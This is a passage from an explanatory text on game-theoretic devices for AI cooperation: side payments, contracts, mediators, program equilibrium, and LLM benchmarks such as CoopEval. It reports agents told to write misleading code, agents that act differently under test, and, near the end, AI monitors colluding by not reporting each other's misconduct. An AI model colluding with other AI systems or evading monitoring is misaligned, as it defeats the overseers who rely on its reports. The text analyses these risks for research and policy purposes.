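The condition on learning also rules out an agent that refuses good offers to seem more expensive. A's cooperation is worth 3 to B, so A could profit by holding out for 2.9. Helou's simulation used a fixed subsidy, already matched to the agent's cost, for a less polluting route, so it doesn't test the search for the right payment either. The subsidy raised welfare and lowered pollution, but the case had only one payer and one agent.

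### Promises between the players

Players can also pay each other. Suppose A and B each make a binding promise to pay the other 2.5 if the other cooperates.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **A defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better for each player whatever the other does. When both cooperate, the two payments cancel, so the arrangement costs nothing.

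It is difficult to get both players to make these promises. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that players who can promise anything may use promises against each other. Suppose B makes the promise above, but A instead promises to pay B 1.1 if A defects and B cooperates, and 10 if both cooperate.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −4.5, 10.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
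| **A defects** | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

B now does best by cooperating in either case, and A then defects and gets 3.9 instead of 3. The promise to pay 10 only makes A's own cooperation too expensive, and A never has to pay it. B could do the same, so the matching promises of 2.5 are not an equilibrium.

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) solves this problem by limiting how much anyone can promise at once. In each round, every player may add promises of payments that depend on the game's outcome, up to a small cap for each outcome. The money can go to another player or be destroyed. Everyone sees the new promises and votes on whether to have another round. A single vote against ends the promising, and the players then choose their actions with all earlier promises in force.

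The main theorem applies to any finite game with a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium, roughly one that a tiny change in the payoffs would not destroy. For any division of the highest possible total payoff that makes every player strictly better off than in that equilibrium, the players have a plan that leads to it if the cap is small enough. Following the plan is a best response at every stage, so it doesn't rely on empty threats. The theorem assumes that promises are binding, that everyone knows everyone's payoffs, and that players can transfer utility to one another.

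In the prisoner's dilemma, a cap of 0.5 on each promise is enough to sustain cooperation. In each of five rounds, both players promise to destroy another 0.5 of their own payoff if they defect while the other cooperates. This lowers a lone defector's payoff from 5 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. If either player departs from the plan, both stop promising and defect. A single promise of 0.5 can't upset mutual defection, because a player facing a defector gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A player who departs from the plan therefore gets at most 1 instead of 3.

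The game is now a stag hunt, so each player should cooperate only if it is at least two thirds sure that the other will. An outsider could remove this doubt by guaranteeing 1.1 to anyone who cooperates alone. Cooperating would then be better whatever the other player did, so both would cooperate and the outsider would never have to pay. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied guarantees of this kind.

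The players still have to agree on how to divide the gain. In one of the paper's examples, a joint project is worth 10 to one player and −3 to the other, and both get 0 without it. In each of six rounds, the first player promises the second player another 1, so they end up with 4 and 3. The same method could support a split of 6.9 and 0.1. Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing on a default, such as equal shares, and acknowledge that their theorem doesn't guarantee players will find a good outcome.

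### Contracts and mediators

A more familiar safeguard is a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs it. B can then refuse A's terms, but would get only 1 without a deal, so B might still accept a contract that gives A 3.9 and B 1.1. Agreeing on a contract therefore involves the same bargaining as selling a bicycle, and hidden information causes the same problems.

Enforcement matters as much for promises as for fines. If a court made players honor only half of their promises, A and B would each have to promise more than 4 instead of more than 2. Some promises are impossible to enforce because nobody outside the deal can tell what the agents did.

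A mediator needs no money. It is a third party, or a program, that acts for any player who asks it to, according to a published rule. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating and at most 1 by playing for itself. If B plays for itself and A delegates, the mediator defects for A, which is A's best move. Delegating is therefore never worse than playing alone. But the players have to trust the mediator to follow its rule and be willing to give it control.

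### Programs that read each other

In 2004 Tennenholtz proposed a way for players to make such commitments without a third party. Each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own program.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. But an extra space in one program makes both defect, even though the programs otherwise behave identically. Agents written separately by two companies would therefore almost never cooperate this way.

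A program can instead look for a mathematical proof of what the other will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies several such programs. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Its proof system proves only true statements, so no other program can defect against DupocBot while it cooperates.

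DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will. Andrew Critch and co-authors showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic. By this theorem, if a system can prove that a statement is true whenever the statement has a proof, then the system can prove the statement. A proof that the copies cooperate would make them cooperate, so the condition holds and the proof exists.

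CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Surprisingly, the same logic shows that two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, because each finds such a proof. Duclaux and colleagues also prove that DupocBot always defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates.

Searching for proofs is too slow for practical use. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what the programs would do by proving theorems about them in about 159,000 lines of machine-checked code, mostly written by language models.

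In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, it cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. Two programs that always simulated each other would never finish, because each simulation would start another. Here each step ends the chain with probability $\varepsilon$, so at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ a chain takes 20 steps on average. The last step is to cooperate and every earlier step copies it, so both programs always cooperate.

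This version is more robust because it responds to what the other program does rather than how its code is written. It cooperates with any program that always cooperates with it, but defectors can exploit it slightly. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a program that always defects gets 1.2 and Oesterheld's program gets 0.95, though the defector would have gotten 3 by cooperating. With these payoffs, defecting only some of the time is also no better than always cooperating, as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/3.

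### The folk theorem for programs

Programs can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem like the one for repeated games. If the players can produce certain payoffs by choosing their actions, possibly at random, and each player gets at least what it can secure on its own (again 1 in the prisoner's dilemma), then some program equilibrium gives those payoffs. The players don't need to be patient, because the punishment comes in the same round as the deviation.

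Very unfair outcomes are also stable, as in the repeated game. Suppose B's program always cooperates with A's, and A's cooperates with B's 35% of the time, but each defects against a program with any other code. A gets 4.3 on average and B gets 1.05. If B submits a different program, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. A player who can commit first to a program like A's could therefore take most of the gain. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since a program that always defects is a best reply to a program that does the same.

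Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, in which programs with higher payoffs became more common, to see which equilibria they would reach. Every population ended in full cooperation. With a larger library of ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. None of the eight programs demands a larger share by cooperating only some of the time, so these simulations don't show how often unfair outcomes would arise.

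### Partly hidden programs

Real agents rarely reveal everything about themselves. A company may let others query its model without showing them how it works. Duclaux and colleagues represent this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code.

They prove that transparency doesn't help if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. In equilibria where players don't choose their programs at random, the outcomes are then exactly those of the original game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Testing an agent from the outside has this weakness if the agent can tell a test from the real interaction. In their experiments, more transparency generally led to more cooperation, except in narrow ranges where transparency was low.

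Enforcement is also a problem for readable programs, because the players have to be sure that the code they read is the code that will run. For a large language model, even that would not be enough, because the model's behavior depends on billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret well enough to prove what it will do.

### Tests of the devices on language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these devices on six language models, each told to maximize its own points. The four games included the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player game about contributing to a public good. For contracts and mediators, each model proposed terms, the models voted, and all played under the winning proposal. The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the models achieved. The last column shows the results when models that earned more were allowed to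 become more common.

| Device | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' past partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract with payments | 80% | 100% |

The large differences are surprising because Tewolde and colleagues prove that most of these devices can support full cooperation in equilibrium. Contracts and mediators can do so, as can repetition and the fuller version of reputation when another round is likely enough. But mutual defection also remains an equilibrium under all of them, so the models still had to reach the cooperative one.

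The models did this worst with reputation, where partners changed every round. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, although theory predicts the opposite.

Contracts worked well partly because a single good proposal was often enough for everyone. Under contracts, however, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the full-cooperation payoff, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude was sometimes too generous. Selection improved the results mainly by removing weaker models such as GPT-4o. In these tests, software enforced every contract perfectly.

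Cobben and colleagues found almost the opposite ranking in their written scenarios. The models reached the best outcome for the group 61% of the time across all games, including 77% of the time in Chicken scenarios but only 47% in those where both players wanted to coordinate but preferred different options. Pairing different models instead of copies of the same one lowered the overall rate by six percentage points, and the harm fell mostly on the more cooperative models.

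The researchers then added a few sentences describing one of five devices to each scenario, and tested six models. A mediator raised the rate of good outcomes by 31 percentage points, from 62%, but contracts raised it by only 3 points. The two studies used these terms differently. Contracts in CoopEval changed the payoffs, while contracts in the study by Cobben and colleagues committed the players to particular actions, and that study treated payments and penalties as separate devices.

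In Chicken, crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Models that learned that the other side would swerve often drove straight on. A player that isn't bound by a commitment, or doesn't believe it is, may exploit the other player's commitment.

The mediator's success also needs a different explanation from the theoretical one. In the scenarios, the mediator privately recommended an action to each player but didn't act for anyone. In a prisoner's dilemma, a recommendation leaves the payoffs unchanged, so a player who cared only about its own payoff would ignore advice to cooperate. The models probably followed the advice because they tend to do what a trusted party suggests. An agent trained harder to maximize its principal's profit might ignore the advice.

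### Language models that write programs

Language models could make program equilibrium more practical, because they can read code without a formal proof. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this ability by asking models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84% when they also scrambled every other name in the code.

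This is good enough to be useful but far from a guarantee, because someone who wants to exploit a reader would look for programs in the remaining 12%. Models were also less accurate on programs that make random choices, which is a drawback for Oesterheld's version.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on Kimi-K2 write programs for two games over ten stages. Before each stage, each agent could see the code its opponent had used in the previous stage. Some agents had instructions to deceive their opponents, for instance by writing misleading code, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents. Both agents used the same model, so the test doesn't show what a much stronger model could do to a weaker one. The games also had many rounds, which makes it hard to separate the effect of readable code from the effect of repetition.

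*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies the same idea to a food-gathering task. It also relies on language models to interpret code.

### Rules found by evolutionary search

A designer could also let a computer search for rules that make a group of agents work well together. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) does this for six language-model agents in a small grid world. The agents belonged to two teams that each had to collect materials for a project. Every ten turns, an overseer removed the agent that had delivered the least.

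The researchers gave all the agents a shared list of rules, which they called a constitution, and scored the group by

$$S = 0.5 \times \text{productivity} + 0.3 \times \text{survival} - 0.2 \times \text{conflict}.$$

A language model proposed changes to the rules, and the search kept the versions that scored best over 30 rounds.

| Rules | Score | Productivity | Survival | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
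| Attack, hoard and put yourself first | 0 | 26% | 0% | 100% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 33% | 9% |
| Found by evolutionary search | **0.556** | 91% | 33% | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from specific instructions, such as delivering materials immediately instead of carrying them around. The agents also talked much less: 62% of their actions were social under the general rules about being helpful, compared with 0.9% under the evolved rules. Survival couldn't rise above 33% because the overseer always removed four of the six agents.

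Kumar and colleagues call the score a measure of stability, but it doesn't show whether the rules are an equilibrium, because every agent received the same rules and the researchers didn't test whether one could gain by ignoring them. Delivering materials at once probably serves each agent's own interest, since the overseer ranks agents by how much they deliver. Other rules might require an agent to sacrifice something, and agents that followed them would then lose out to selfish ones, as agents given a concern for the group do.

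The search could also test rules in a complete simulation of the world, where bad rules harmed no one. The researchers ran each list of rules ten times in the same world the search had optimized it for. It is unknown whether the evolved rules would work as well with other agents or in another environment.

### Agreements that harm outsiders

All of this assumes that cooperation is good, but it can harm people outside the agreement. Suppose A and B are sellers, and cooperating means keeping prices high. Together they gain 4 by cooperating instead of competing. If buyers lose 1.38 for every 1 that sellers gain, as in the market with four sellers, the buyers lose about 5.5. Promises, mediators and readable programs would all help the sellers at the buyers' expense. Tewolde and colleagues warn about this use of their results. Coase's solution would require including the buyers in the deal, which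 is hard when there are thousands of them.

An authority that counts the buyers' losses can fine high prices instead of low ones. But the sellers can respond by promising each other more, which costs them nothing when both cooperate, so the fine has to be large enough to remove any joint gain from the agreement. If each seller that cooperates pays a fine $f$, the sellers together get $6 - 2f$ when both cooperate and $5 - f$ when only one does. Both totals are below the 2 they get from competing only if $f$ is above 3. A fine slightly above 2 would keep both sellers from charging high prices together, but one could still charge a high price in return for a payment from the other.

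Duclaux and colleagues worry about a different group of outsiders, the people who rely on AI systems to monitor each other. A developer might ask one model to report another's misconduct. If each model would gain by reporting the other, but both would be better off if neither reported than if both did, they are in a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping quiet. The researchers cite reports that some agents ended their own runs to get information for others during the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

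In that case the developer would want the models to have as little information as possible about each other, since transparency makes collusion easier to sustain. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that readable programs also let regulators and safety researchers inspect what an agent will do. A regulator can keep this benefit without helping agents collude by requiring companies to show it their agents' code while keeping that code hidden from other agents. This works only if the agents can't get information about each other another way, for example by recognizing that they are copies of the same model.
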